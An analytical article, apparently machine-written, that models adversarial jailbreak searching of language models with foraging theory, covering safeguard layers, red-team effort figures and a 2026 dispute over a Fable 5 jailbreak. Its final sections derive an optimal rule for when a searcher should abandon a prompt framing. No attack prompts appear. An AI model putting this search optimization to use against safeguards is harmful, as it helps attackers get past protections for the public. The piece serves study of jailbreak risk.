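# Modelling how adversarial users search a language model's outputs for harmful completions

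## What does it mean to search a language model for a forbidden answer?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Its developers usually train it to decline certain requests, such as for help making a chemical weapon or breaking into a company's network, and add filters that catch some of what the training misses. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. Some people stop after a refusal, while others reword the request, try another approach or switch to a different model until something works or they lose patience.

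An adversarial user is searching in the sense that they want a harmful completion, do not know which prompt will produce it, and spend time or money on every attempt. Information foraging theory covers searches of this kind and explains how people divide their effort between sources of information. Applying it to language models requires first defining a refusal.

### A refusal is one draw

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. For a prompt x and a response y made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ, the probability of the whole response is the product of the steps:

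p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A language model assigns a probability p(y | x) to each possible response y to a prompt x, and some of those responses may be harmful. The sum of p(y | x) over all the harmful responses, written q(x), is the chance that one attempt, meaning one prompt and the response it draws, produces a harmful response. Refusal training lowers q(x), but rarely to zero, because the formula that turns the model's internal scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. A user who sees a refusal has learned the outcome of only one attempt, and with q(x) at 5%, that outcome would occur 95 times in 100.

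Two settings can limit what a searcher finds by repeating a prompt. Many services exclude the least likely tokens before sampling, which can make some responses impossible to get from a given prompt. An operator can also set the software to choose the most likely token every time, so the same prompt mostly returns the same reply. Under either setting, the searcher can continue by changing the prompt, which changes the distribution of responses.

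The security company Gray Swan publishes something close to q(x) for current models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives, for 54 models, the chance of a break within one attempt when testers seek help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 the figure was 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of these attempts run over several turns of conversation rather than a single prompt and reply, and each figure pools many attacks. A rate of 5.7% could therefore mean that every attack works about one time in eighteen, or that one attack in eighteen works nearly always and the rest never do. A searcher whose attack fails would benefit from repeating it in the first case, but would need to try a different attack in the second.

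### The layers around the model

The user of a commercial system always deals with safeguards as well as the model. Anthropic lists four kinds for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026: access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring.

Access controls determine who can use a model. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of vetted cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Safety training produces the model's refusals. Classifiers are separate AI systems that monitor the conversation and intervene when a request or a reply looks dangerous. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests in Fable's place, and the user gets a notice. Offline monitoring happens afterwards.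 Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic from its strongest models, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests that look innocent individually. Some companies also ban accounts or pay outsiders to report weaknesses.

The chance that a single attempt succeeds is the product of the layers' failure rates. Suppose a filter lets through one harmful request in ten, the model complies with one in ten of those, and a second filter misses one in ten of the resulting answers. Then one attempt in a thousand succeeds. The real rate may be higher, because the searcher chooses the requests, and wording that gets past one layer may get past the next for the same reason. Still, every layer has to fail for an attempt to succeed. When an outside researcher announced a jailbreak of Fable 5, SecurityWeek reported Anthropic's reply that the classifiers keep running even when someone overcomes the model's own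 refusals.

Monitoring and bans reduce the number of attempts a searcher can make, but they don't change the odds that the first attempt succeeds.

These defenses also affect ordinary users. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless but close to what it prohibits. It calls this buffer the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. By its early count, fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the fallback. A developer can always make a model harder to search by having it refuse more, but can't simply reduce q(x) to zero this way, because the added refusals would also block harmless requests.

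### What counts as finding something

People use "jailbreak" for very different results. The narrowest is a single harmful response to one request. The model may not produce it again when sampled a second time, and it may not be useful for any other request.

A universal jailbreak can be reused, but sources define its scope differently. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, applies the term to attacks that work across a range of malicious requests for a given model. Anthropic defines it more strictly, as a prompt, script or piece of software that lets the user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, allows for universal jailbreaks that work across unrelated subjects, from hacking to biological weapons. A jailbreak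 that works for all of biology and nothing else would meet the institute's definition but perhaps not Anthropic's.

A searcher who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it, so the effort per answer falls with each further request it unlocks, while a search for a one-off answer yields only that answer. For example, seven hours spent finding a jailbreak that then works for a hundred requests comes to about four minutes per request.

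A model can comply with a harmful request without providing uplift, the usual word for help in causing serious harm that the person could not have got from other sources, such as a search engine. The UK institute warns that compliance in its own results does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. The researcher's jailbreak of Fable 5 is an example, at least by Anthropic's account, which says that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information already in public sources.

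Anthropic's draft severity scale scores a jailbreak separately on capability gain, breadth, how easily someone who knows the technique can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops, however broad or easy the jailbreak is. One worked example concerns Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would rate as serious. The same jailbreak with the same output would score nothing today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Severity on this scale therefore depends on what other tools are available, which makes it hard to judge from a transcript alone.

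CNAS proposes similar criteria but adds depth, meaning whether the jailbreak holds for one reply, for a conversation, or for a long task in which the model acts on its own. This criterion seems worth adding because deeper jailbreaks can take longer to find. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Xander Davies, who leads the UK institute's red team (people who attack a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses), wrote that his group got single harmful answers from Fable 5 within hours but needed two more days to get multi-step tasks, and then succeeded only sometimes.

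### After the refusal

A searcher who has just met a refusal can try again, change approach, or stop.

Trying again means making another attempt within the same framing, or general way of putting the request. The searcher may send identical words and hope for a better output, or adjust the details. Changing approach means using a different framing or taking the request to another model. This usually takes more effort than another attempt, because the searcher has to think of the new framing and learn how the model responds to it. That extra effort is the switching cost. Stopping takes no further effort, but the searcher gives up whatever the next attempt might have produced.

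The choice is hard because a live framing, which has some real chance of success on each attempt, and a dead one, which has none, both produce refusals. Suppose a searcher thinks a framing is equally likely to be dead or to work one time in ten. One refusal lowers the probability that the framing is live only from 50% to about 47%, so the searcher must decide whether to try it again with almost no new information. An animal faces much the same decision at a berry bush that has yielded nothing for a minute, and the foraging model treats the framing as the bush.

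### Who is searching

How the decision goes depends on what the searcher wants and can afford.

The curious user wants to see whether the model can give a forbidden answer. Any reply that looks forbidden will do, even if it is wrong. This user might spend an evening searching, and can stop at any point without losing much.

Paid testers are employed to keep searching for weaknesses before someone else finds them. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes Davies and his team pressing a model until it produced instructions for a lethal mixture. They needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot, and they pass their findings to the companies. CNAS cites an Anthropic exercise from January 2026 that ran to more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts and found some narrower jailbreaks but no universal one.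 A long unsuccessful search is still evidence about the safeguards, and testers are the only searchers in this list who are paid to produce it.

Malicious users need an answer that is correct and usable, often several in sequence, and may lack the knowledge to tell a good answer from a bad one. Anthropic expects some of them to be well motivated and well funded, such as those who could make money from cyberattacks. Unlike testers, they risk bans and exposure. They also have no reason to stay with one model, so those who only want the answer will use whichever is cheapest to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that when the research group FAR.AI tested four leading systems in July 2026, two held and two were broken for under $300 each.

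An automated searcher is a program that writes prompts, sends them, scores the replies and tries again. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that used an attacking model against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 over 7,826 harmful requests. An automated searcher does not get bored or discouraged, and it stops where its operator has told it to. It is a tool with no goal of its own, and both testers and criminals can run one. It needs separate treatment because its search is limited by money for computing rather than by a person's time and patience, and because a theory of how people forage may fit it badly.

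### Why effort is the thing to measure

The simpler question of whether anyone can jailbreak a system cannot distinguish well-defended systems from poorly defended ones, because the answer is almost always yes. The UK institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. CNAS gives a reason to expect this to continue: a model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse, and no finite set of examples settles every possible request.

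Systems can differ in how much effort the search takes. The institute tested two systems six months apart, and both were jailbroken, one after ten minutes of expert work and the other after more than seven hours. Anthropic considers it likely impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so its stated aim for Fable 5 is to make those that remain slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

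Whether a harmful completion exists at all still matters when one success could do irreversible damage, even if finding it takes hours. The effort needed to break a system also isn't fixed. The ten-minute break relied on a weakness that was already public, so the ten minutes don't include the time someone else spent finding it.

The events of June 2026 showed how much can depend on the distinction. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. On June 12 the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The order was the government's first use of export controls to restrict an AI model. A report by Amazon researchers had prompted it. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case,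 to write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

Nobody disputed that the researchers had obtained those outputs, but the two sides disagreed about their significance. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the technique narrow, said that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass, and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. The administration pointed to a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". Some security practitioners doubted that it was a jailbreak. Willison (2026) quoted one view that the prompts had worked because they were ordinary defensive requests, like those people make when fixing their own code. On June 18 four members of Congress asked the Commerce Department for the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether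 unrestricted models had the same capability. The Office of Rep. Liccardo published their letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the government lifted the controls on June 30 and that Fable 5 came back on July 1. By then Anthropic had tested the report's findings on weaker models. Several could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. This is strong evidence that the jailbreak gave an attacker little extra capability, although it comes from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from showing it. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic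 agreed as part of the settlement to look actively for security risks in the models and to notify the government of malicious activity.

Five months later, on November 30, the company voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

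## What does information foraging theory say?

Since the 1960s, ecologists have studied how animals looking for food choose between staying and moving on. Green, in *The Future of Optimal Foraging Theory*, traces the subject to two papers published back to back in *The American Naturalist* in 1966. MacArthur and Pianka's paper dealt with which prey and places an animal should choose. Emlen's paper predicted an animal's diet from an explicit mathematical model. The basic theory was in place by 1976, and biologists spent the next ten years testing it. David Stephens and John Krebs summed up the field in a 1986 book that Green calls the definitive treatment.

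The models assume that an animal that forages more efficiently, usually in terms of energy, survives and reproduces better, so natural selection has produced efficient foragers. Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov set out this assumption in *Optimal foraging*. The two models ecologists have studied most are the patch model, which concerns how long to stay in one place, and the diet model, which concerns which items to pursue. Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, applied both to people looking for information, replacing energy with the value of what a person finds.

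### When to leave a patch

A patch is a place where food is plentiful, such as a berry bush. A bird that lands on one eats the easy berries first, so it finds fewer per minute the longer it stays. If it leaves, it eats nothing on the way to the next bush. The best time to leave depends on how fast the berries are running out and how far away the next bush is.

The marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, identifies the best time for a forager to leave a patch. Equation of the Month's *The Marginal Value Theorem* (2011) credits Parker and Stuart with formalizing the same idea in the same year.

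Suppose all patches are alike. Let g(t) be the food a forager has collected after t minutes in a patch, and let b be the travel time between patches. A full cycle of travel and feeding takes b + t minutes, so the average rate of gain is

R(t) = g(t) / (b + t)

To find the stay that makes R as large as possible, take the derivative and set it to zero:

R′(t) = [g′(t) × (b + t) − g(t)] / (b + t)² = 0

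The expression in square brackets must then be zero, which gives

g′(t) = g(t) / (b + t) = R(t)

Here g′(t) is the rate of gain at time t, measured in food per minute. The forager does best to leave when this rate has dropped to the average over the whole cycle, including travel. Before that point, another minute in the patch brings in more food than an average minute does, and afterwards it brings in less. Charnov calls this threshold the "average capture rate for the habitat", as quoted by Dunning in *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models*.

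This requires gains to slow down eventually. If a patch yielded food at a constant rate until it was empty, that rate would always be higher than the average, which includes travel time, so the forager should stay until the food ran out.

As an example, let g(t) = G(1 − exp(−t/10)), with t in minutes. G is all the food in the patch, and the forager takes about a tenth of what remains each minute. Substituting this into the condition above gives exp(t/10) = 1 + (b + t)/10, which a computer can solve for t given any travel time b.

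| Travel time | Best stay | Share of the patch eaten | Average gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4.2 minutes | 34% | 6.6% of G |
| 10 minutes | 11.5 minutes | 68% | 3.2% of G |
| 40 minutes | 19.4 minutes | 86% | 1.4% of G |

In general, a forager stays longer when travel takes longer, because a longer journey lowers the best average rate the forager can achieve, and the current rate takes longer to fall to a lower average. But the stay grows more slowly than the journey. Increasing travel from 10 minutes to 40 lengthens the stay by only about 70%.

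G has dropped out of the equation. Doubling the food in every patch doubles both the current rate and the average rate, so the best stay doesn't change. The best stay does depend on how a patch compares with the rest. With ten minutes of travel, a bird that finds one bush with twice the usual berries should stay about 18 minutes instead of 11.5. It should ignore a bush with less than about a third of the usual amount, because it would gather even the first berries there more slowly than its average rate.

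The theorem gives the best moment to leave a patch but no method for recognizing it. Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, warns against reading the theorem as an instruction to measure the current rate of gain and leave when that rate equals the average. An animal could follow a different rule, as long as it leaves every type of patch at the same rate of gain. The theorem also ignores how patches are laid out in space, as Nolting, Hinkelman and Brassil point out in *A Spatially Explicit Analogue of Charnov's Marginal Value Theorem*.

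### Which items are worth handling

A forager also meets items one at a time, and each takes time to catch, open and eat. Ecologists call this handling. The diet model determines which items are worth it. Pilgrim, Guo and Hills (2021), in *The Rising Entropy of English in the Attention Economy*, derive it for people choosing what to read. Suppose items of type i turn up λᵢ times per minute of searching, have value uᵢ and take tᵢ minutes to handle, and that searching stops during handling. The overall rate of gain is then

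R = (sum of λᵢuᵢ) / (1 + sum of λᵢtᵢ)

where both sums run over the types the forager accepts. Handling an item costs tᵢ × R, the value the forager could have collected elsewhere in the same time. An item is therefore worth taking only if uᵢ/tᵢ, its profitability, is at least R.

Information foraging theory says that foragers should be more selective when valuable items are easier to find. Suppose a researcher in an archive finds an excellent document, worth 10 points, once every ten minutes of searching. There are also mediocre documents worth 2 points, and any document takes two minutes to read. Reading only the excellent ones yields 0.1 × 10 / (1 + 0.1 × 2), or 0.83 points per minute. A mediocre document yields 1 point per minute of reading, so the researcher should read those too. If excellent documents turned up twice as often, reading only those would yield 1.43 points per minute, and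 the researcher should skip the mediocre ones.

In information foraging theory's diet model, the number of mediocre documents doesn't affect whether a forager should read them. Pirolli and Card give the example of junk mail, which someone with better things to read should ignore, however much of it arrives. The model also predicts that a forager either always takes a given type of item or never does.

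### How the predictions fared with animals

The models did badly at predicting exact numbers. Stephens and Krebs reviewed 125 studies and found a clear quantitative fit in 11. About 64% of the studies were not designed to test quantitative predictions, so this is slightly weaker evidence against the models than it seems. But Stephens and Krebs accepted each study's own interpretation of its results, and critics disputed even some of the 11.

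The predicted direction of the effects held up much better. Stephens reports that longer travel led to longer stays in nearly every case biologists examined. He knew of only two exceptions, one experiment in which travel time made no difference and another in which its effect persisted when it should have disappeared. Animals also tended to choose more profitable prey. Gray, a critic who dismissed this prediction as trivially obvious, still found support for it in more than 75% of the relevant studies. Schoener replied that before foraging theory, ecologists had mostly argued about whether animals were selective at all.

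The prediction that animals always take or always ignore a given type of item consistently failed. Stephens had already shown that this prediction no longer follows from the model if an animal's choices vary even slightly. Results were mixed on whether an item's own abundance affects whether animals take it.

Longer stays after longer travel are weak evidence that animals maximize their average rate of gain, because many other models that favor more food in less time predict the same thing. Some experiments are direct evidence against rate maximizing. Caraco and colleagues offered yellow-eyed juncos, a small songbird, a choice between a steady supply of food and a variable one with the same average. A rate maximizer would be indifferent. Juncos that were getting enough to maintain their weight preferred the steady supply, while underfed ones preferred the variable one. One explanation is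 that the birds were minimizing the chance of getting too little food. If the average amount isn't enough, a variable supply gives them a better chance of getting what they need. Animals also often prefer a small meal now to a larger one later, even when waiting would bring in more over time.

Green doubts that the choice given to the juncos is very relevant to nature, where two options rarely have exactly the same average. But he agrees that animals don't always maximize the long-run rate, because an animal that starves today can't benefit from a big meal tomorrow.

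Animals also tend to stay in patches longer than is optimal under the theorem. *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process* (Davidson and El Hady, 2018) treats this overstaying as a standard experimental finding that a good model has to explain. In the worked example with ten minutes of travel, leaving 3.5 minutes late lowers the average gain by only about 2%, while leaving 3.5 minutes early lowers it by about 4%. A forager unsure of the best time to leave would therefore do better to err on the late side. That might explain some of the overstaying, but the asymmetry is a property of this particular curve and isn't evidence of what real animals are weighing up.

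### From food to documents

Pirolli and Card, who worked at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, used a program called Scatter/Gather as their first example. It sorted a large collection of documents into about ten clusters and showed typical words and titles from each. The user could scroll through the titles in a cluster, or select several clusters and have the program sort their contents again.

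In the model, each cluster is a patch, and the gain is the number of relevant documents the user collects. Scatter/Gather listed the titles in a cluster in no useful order, so relevant ones turned up at a roughly constant rate and the gain curve was a straight line. Pirolli and Card calculated that if the program listed the most relevant titles first, the curve would rise steeply and then flatten, so users would collect documents faster and should leave each cluster sooner. Animals mostly have to take patches as they find them, but people can improve theirs by sorting and filtering. *Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) includes this enrichment in the patch model.

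The 1995 paper illustrated the theory more than it tested it. Scatter/Gather couldn't sort titles within a cluster at the time, so the prediction went untested. The timings came from four people, including Pirolli and Card. The two researchers did not assume that people have perfect information or unlimited ability to calculate, and they expected people to settle for options that were good enough. By "optimal" they meant the most rewarding behaviour in a given environment, though other constraints may keep people from achieving it.

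### Information scent

Someone looking at a page of links can't see the pages they lead to and has to guess from the text. Pirolli and Card call cues such as titles, headings and link text "information scent". These cues let a searcher judge whether a path will be useful before following it to the end.

Scent matters so much because each wrong choice can lead to more wrong choices. A user looking for a page five clicks away visits five pages if every choice is right, but could visit 62 if they explore two links on every page.

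Fu and Pirolli (2007), in *SNIF-ACT*, built a computer model of a person browsing the web that calculates scent from word statistics. The user's goal is a set of words, such as "medical treatments for cancer", and a link is another set, such as "cell", "patient", "dose" and "beam". For each pair, SNIF-ACT looks up how much more often the two words occur near each other in a large collection of text than they would by chance:

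S(i, j) ≈ log [ p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j)) ]

Here p(i, j) is the probability that goal word i and link word j occur close together, and p(i) and p(j) are the probabilities that each word occurs. Word pairs that occur together only as often as chance predicts score zero. The scent of a link is the sum of these scores over all pairs, with each link word's scores multiplied by a weight that shrinks as the link gets longer. Without the weight, a link could score well by containing many words. The association scores come entirely from the text collection, so Fu and Pirolli could calculate them without user data.

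SNIF-ACT then chooses among links at random, favoring those with more scent:

P(link n) = exp(scent of n / τ) / sum over all links j of exp(scent of j / τ)

Language models use the same kind of formula to turn scores into token probabilities. τ sets how noisy the choice is. When τ is 1 and there are two links, one with a scent of 3 and one with a scent of 2, the user chooses the first about 73% of the time.

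The original version, SNIF-ACT 1.0, evaluates every link on a page before choosing one. It leaves a website when the expected value per unit of time of continuing there falls below the long-run average for similar tasks. This is the theorem's condition, with expected value in place of food.

SNIF-ACT 2.0 evaluates links one at a time. After each, it either looks at another, clicks the best so far or goes back to the previous page. Going back becomes more attractive as the average scent of the current page drops below that of earlier pages:

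value of going back = average scent of previous pages − average scent of the links seen on this page − cost of going back

The last term acts like travel time in the patch model, since raising it makes the program stay longer. Fu and Pirolli give the example of a page where scent falls from 10 to 2 over the first five links and stays at 2, after earlier pages whose scent averaged 10. Once the program has evaluated four links, it is more likely to click the best one than to look at another. If it still hasn't clicked after eight, it is most likely to go back.

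There is good evidence for the theory's account of how people choose links. Fu and Pirolli tested SNIF-ACT 2.0, the second version of the program, on 590 browsing sessions by 74 people, who were looking for specific information on Yahoo's help pages or on an internal company site. They compared how often people and the program chose each link. The program accounted for 91% of the variation on the Yahoo site and 69% on the company site, compared with 62% and 35% for the earlier version and 45% and 3% for a model based on the position of links on the page. These figures somewhat overstate the program's accuracy, because Fu and Pirolli excluded the least visited pages and put the program back on the user's path whenever it left that path. When the program browsed freely, it found the target less often than people did on easy tasks. It also failed on four tasks that nobody completed.

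The evidence on leaving is more limited. SNIF-ACT 2.0 accounted for 80% and 73% of the variation in how often people went back from each page, but these people stayed on one website. The only test of leaving a website involved four people doing two tasks each. Average scent dropped just before they left and tended to be higher on the page they went to next, as the theory predicts. But the drop could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.56), so the abstract's claim that the model matches decisions to leave a site well is too strong.

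All of these people had a definite goal and were searching unfamiliar material. Fu and Pirolli acknowledge that experts may search differently, and that their model doesn't cover people who start with only a vague idea of what they want.

### Foragers who have to learn

The marginal value theorem assumes that the forager already knows the average rate of gain and how quickly each patch runs out. Eliassen (2009) notes that the classic models often don't explain how an animal could arrive at the best behavior. A bird in a new wood has no average to compare with. If it finds little food, it can't tell whether the patch is poor or it was unlucky, and a user who has just met a refusal faces the same uncertainty.

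Oaten (1977) pointed out that a forager may leave a patch because it learns from experience that the patch was never any good, a reason Charnov's model lacks. Even crude learning can help a lot. Green describes a model in which spiders either kept their webs in place or moved them, regardless of what they had caught. He showed that a spider that stayed after catching something and moved after catching nothing would do much better than either, though he didn't claim this was the best possible rule.

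Evidence-accumulation models deal with the problem more systematically. Neuroscientists originally used them for decisions such as judging an uncertain image, in which the brain adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold. Davidson and El Hady applied the idea to leaving a patch. Their forager keeps a running average of its gains across the whole environment, which stands in for the average it would otherwise have to know. It also keeps a tally x, which starts at zero in each new patch and changes according to

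dx/dt = α − r(t) + noise

where r(t) is the rate at which food is coming in and α is a constant drift. When x reaches a threshold, the forager leaves. The threshold depends on the running average, so a forager in a rich environment leaves sooner.

The forager's strategy depends on α and the threshold. If α is positive and the threshold is above zero, time without food brings the forager closer to leaving, and each find delays it. This suits a forager that doesn't know how much food a patch holds. If α is zero and the threshold is negative, the forager counts what it has eaten and leaves after a fixed amount. When food arrives smoothly, there is no noise and the running average is correct, the model can be set so that the forager leaves at exactly the optimal time given by the marginal value theorem under either strategy.

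The strategies lead to different behaviour when a patch isn't what the forager expected. In the worked example, with ten minutes of travel and α equal to a typical patch's initial food rate, the forager stays 11.5 minutes in a typical patch. It leaves an empty one after about 4.6 minutes, provided its running average hardly changes in that time. This is its giving-up point, the amount of failure after which it moves on. A forager that only counts what it has eaten would never leave an empty patch, so Davidson and El Hady add a version in which waiting also moves it towards leaving.

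Learning doesn't explain overstaying in this model. The running average rises while the forager feeds and falls while it travels, so it is slightly too high when the forager decides to leave. Even without noise, the simulated foragers therefore leave a little early. To get stays as long as those of real animals, Davidson and El Hady had to add a separate assumption about how much a forager values extra food when food is plentiful.

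The study is theoretical and uses simulations, but it cites an experiment on macaques that fits the general idea. As a patch ran out, activity in the monkeys' dorsal anterior cingulate cortex rose until it reached a threshold, and the animals then switched patches. Distinguishing the strategies would require patches with more or less food than the forager expects. In a patch with twice the usual food, a forager that becomes less inclined to leave with each find would stay about 22 minutes, while one that leaves after a set number of finds would be gone in about four.

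## What are the patches and the prey when someone iterates prompts?

No published study appears to have fitted a foraging model to real jailbreak sessions. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) comes closest, with a mathematical sketch of an attacker who learns about a system's defenses from each reply, but it doesn't use foraging theory or test the sketch on any attacks. Anyone who models persistent prompting as foraging therefore has to decide what represents the patch, the prey and the journey between patches, and some of those decisions can't yet be based on measurements.

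Researchers have identified patches and prey in other tasks. Napoletano, Boccignone and Tisato (2014), in *Attentive monitoring of multiple video streams driven by a Bayesian foraging strategy*, treated an observer of several video streams as a forager, with each stream as a patch and the faces and bodies in it as prey. *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017) applied a similar approach to a strategy game, with places on the game map as patches. Nielsen, in *Information Foraging Theory*, extends the theory to AI chatbots. *Information Farming* (2026) questions whether the foraging model will last and argues that generative AI is changing how people look for information.

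### What corresponds to what

| In foraging | In a search for a harmful answer | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Prey | A usable harmful answer | Partly measured: testers grade compliance, which doesn't show that an answer is accurate |
| Patch | A framing | Assumed: published break rates, such as Gray Swan's, pool many attacks |
| Time in a patch | Attempts within one framing | Measured as a total; the division into framings is assumed |
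| Travel | Devising a new framing, opening a new account or learning how another model responds | Assumed: published hours, such as the UK institute's seven, cover whole searches |
| Scent | What a reply reveals about whether the framing is worth pursuing | Assumed |
| A patch running out | The searcher's falling belief that the framing is live | Assumed |

The prey depends on who is searching. Counting every compliant reply as a success may be appropriate for a curious user, but it overstates how often a malicious user finds an answer they can use.

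The patch is the weakest part of the mapping because framings lack the clear edges of a berry bush. Two people reading the same session could disagree about where one framing ends and the next begins. If they count every small rewording as a new framing, each framing gets only one attempt, and a theory about when to leave a patch has nothing to predict.

Patches also nest, since a framing sits inside a conversation and a conversation takes place with a particular model. An earlier refusal stays in the text the model responds to next, so even starting a fresh conversation counts as a move between patches, though a small one. Switching models is a bigger move, although the searcher may be able to reuse the old framing.

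Moving to a new patch is much harder at some of these levels than at others. Starting a new conversation takes seconds, devising a new framing takes thought, and opening a new account after a ban may take money or a wait. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model below expresses the time, effort and money a move takes as an equivalent number of attempts, s. If s is 10, setting up a new framing takes as much effort as making ten attempts.

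The model also leaves out scent. The searcher learns only whether each attempt succeeded, although real replies often reveal more than that.

### Failures use up belief

Charnov's forager gathers many items from a patch that gradually empties. Someone looking for a harmful answer may need only one, and gains nothing until they get it. A refusal also doesn't deplete the prompt's framing, so if that framing can produce a harmful answer, the tenth attempt could be as likely to work as the first.

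The searcher's confidence, on the other hand, does run down. Let p be the probability that a new framing is live, and let q be the probability that an attempt within a live framing succeeds. Attempts within a dead framing always fail. After k failures in a row, Bayes' rule gives

P(live | k failures) = p(1 − q)ᵏ / [p(1 − q)ᵏ + 1 − p]

Multiplying this probability by q gives the chance that the next attempt succeeds. Suppose, purely for illustration, that p is 0.3 and q is 0.2. The first attempt has a 6% chance of success. After five failures, the probability that the framing is live has dropped from 30% to about 12%, so the next attempt has only about a 2.5% chance. To the searcher this looks much like a patch running out, even though the framing hasn't changed.

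This is Oaten's reason for leaving a patch, and *Normative theory of patch foraging decisions* (Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady, 2020) works out the mathematics for patches that never empty. The forager tries to find a high-yielding patch and stay there, and it leaves a patch when its belief that the patch is high-yielding falls to a threshold.

*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) describes two rules from the foraging literature for giving up on a patch: leave after a set time in the patch, or leave after a set time since the last find. For a searcher who finds nothing until the end of the search, both rules reduce to leaving after n failures.

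### What one success costs

How large should n be? Start with a single visit to a framing. The searcher pays s to set it up. If the framing is dead, which has probability 1 − p, they make n attempts and leave. If it is live, they stop at the first success or after n failures, which takes [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]/q attempts on average. The expected cost of one visit is therefore

s + (1 − p)n + p[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]/q

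The visit ends in success only if the framing is live and at least one of the n attempts works, which has probability p[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]. If every new framing is an independent draw with the same p and q, the expected number of visits is one divided by this probability. Multiplying the cost of a visit by the number of visits gives the expected cost of the first success:

C(n) = [s + (1 − p)n] / {p[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]} + 1/q

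The final term, 1/q, is the expected number of prompts the searcher would need to succeed in a framing already known to be live. The rest of the formula gives the extra prompts needed to find such a framing and stay in it long enough. The formula adapts an equation that Kilpatrick and colleagues derived for the time a forager takes to settle in a good patch. In this version, dead framings are assumed to yield nothing, and the total includes the prompts used in the final, successful framing.

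With p at 0.3 and q at 0.2, the costs come out as follows.

| Failures before leaving (n) | Chance that one more attempt would succeed | Expected cost when s = 1 | Expected cost when s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 33 | 183 |
| 3 | 3.6% | 26 | 88 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 27 | 72 |
| 8 | 1.3% | 31 | 67 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 56 | 86 |

When switching framings takes little effort, the searcher does best to leave a framing after three failures. The search then takes effort equal to about 26 attempts, of which about 19 are real attempts and seven go to setting up seven framings. When each switch takes as much effort as ten attempts, the searcher does best to leave after eight failures, and the total rises to about 67. The searcher then tries only about four framings, but setting them up accounts for more than half of the total.

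So the model keeps the best-supported prediction from animal foraging, that longer travel leads to longer stays, and a version of Charnov's rule. One more attempt takes one unit of effort and, if it works, saves the searcher C, the total expected effort of starting again with a new framing. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 1/C, which is also the average number of successes per unit of effort. With s at 1, that threshold is about 3.8%. The chance of success is 4.3% after two failures and 3.6% after three, so the searcher should abandon the framing after the third failure.

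A live framing produces three failures in a row about 51% of the time, so a searcher who leaves after three failures abandons about half of the live framings they try. Leaving is still the better choice, because the searcher can't tell live framings from dead ones and switching to a new one takes little effort. If they could tell on arrival, the expected number of attempts would fall from 26 to about eight. Most of the attempts in this example therefore come from not knowing which framings are live, and informative replies could save a searcher many of them.

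The best n barely depends on how common live framings are. If p fell from 30% to 1%, with s at 1, the search would take about 820 attempts instead of 26. The searcher should still leave a framing after three failures, because every alternative has become less promising too. Similarly, doubling the food in every patch in the berry example left the best length of stay unchanged.

The best n also doesn't depend on how many answers the searcher wants, provided that a live framing works for all of them. After the first success, the searcher knows that the framing is live, and each further answer takes 1/q attempts, or five. With s at 1, ten answers would take about 71 attempts in total, or about seven each. A framing that works for every answer is the universal jailbreak described earlier. It makes the search even less like ordinary foraging, because the patch keeps yielding until the company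 closes it or bans the user.

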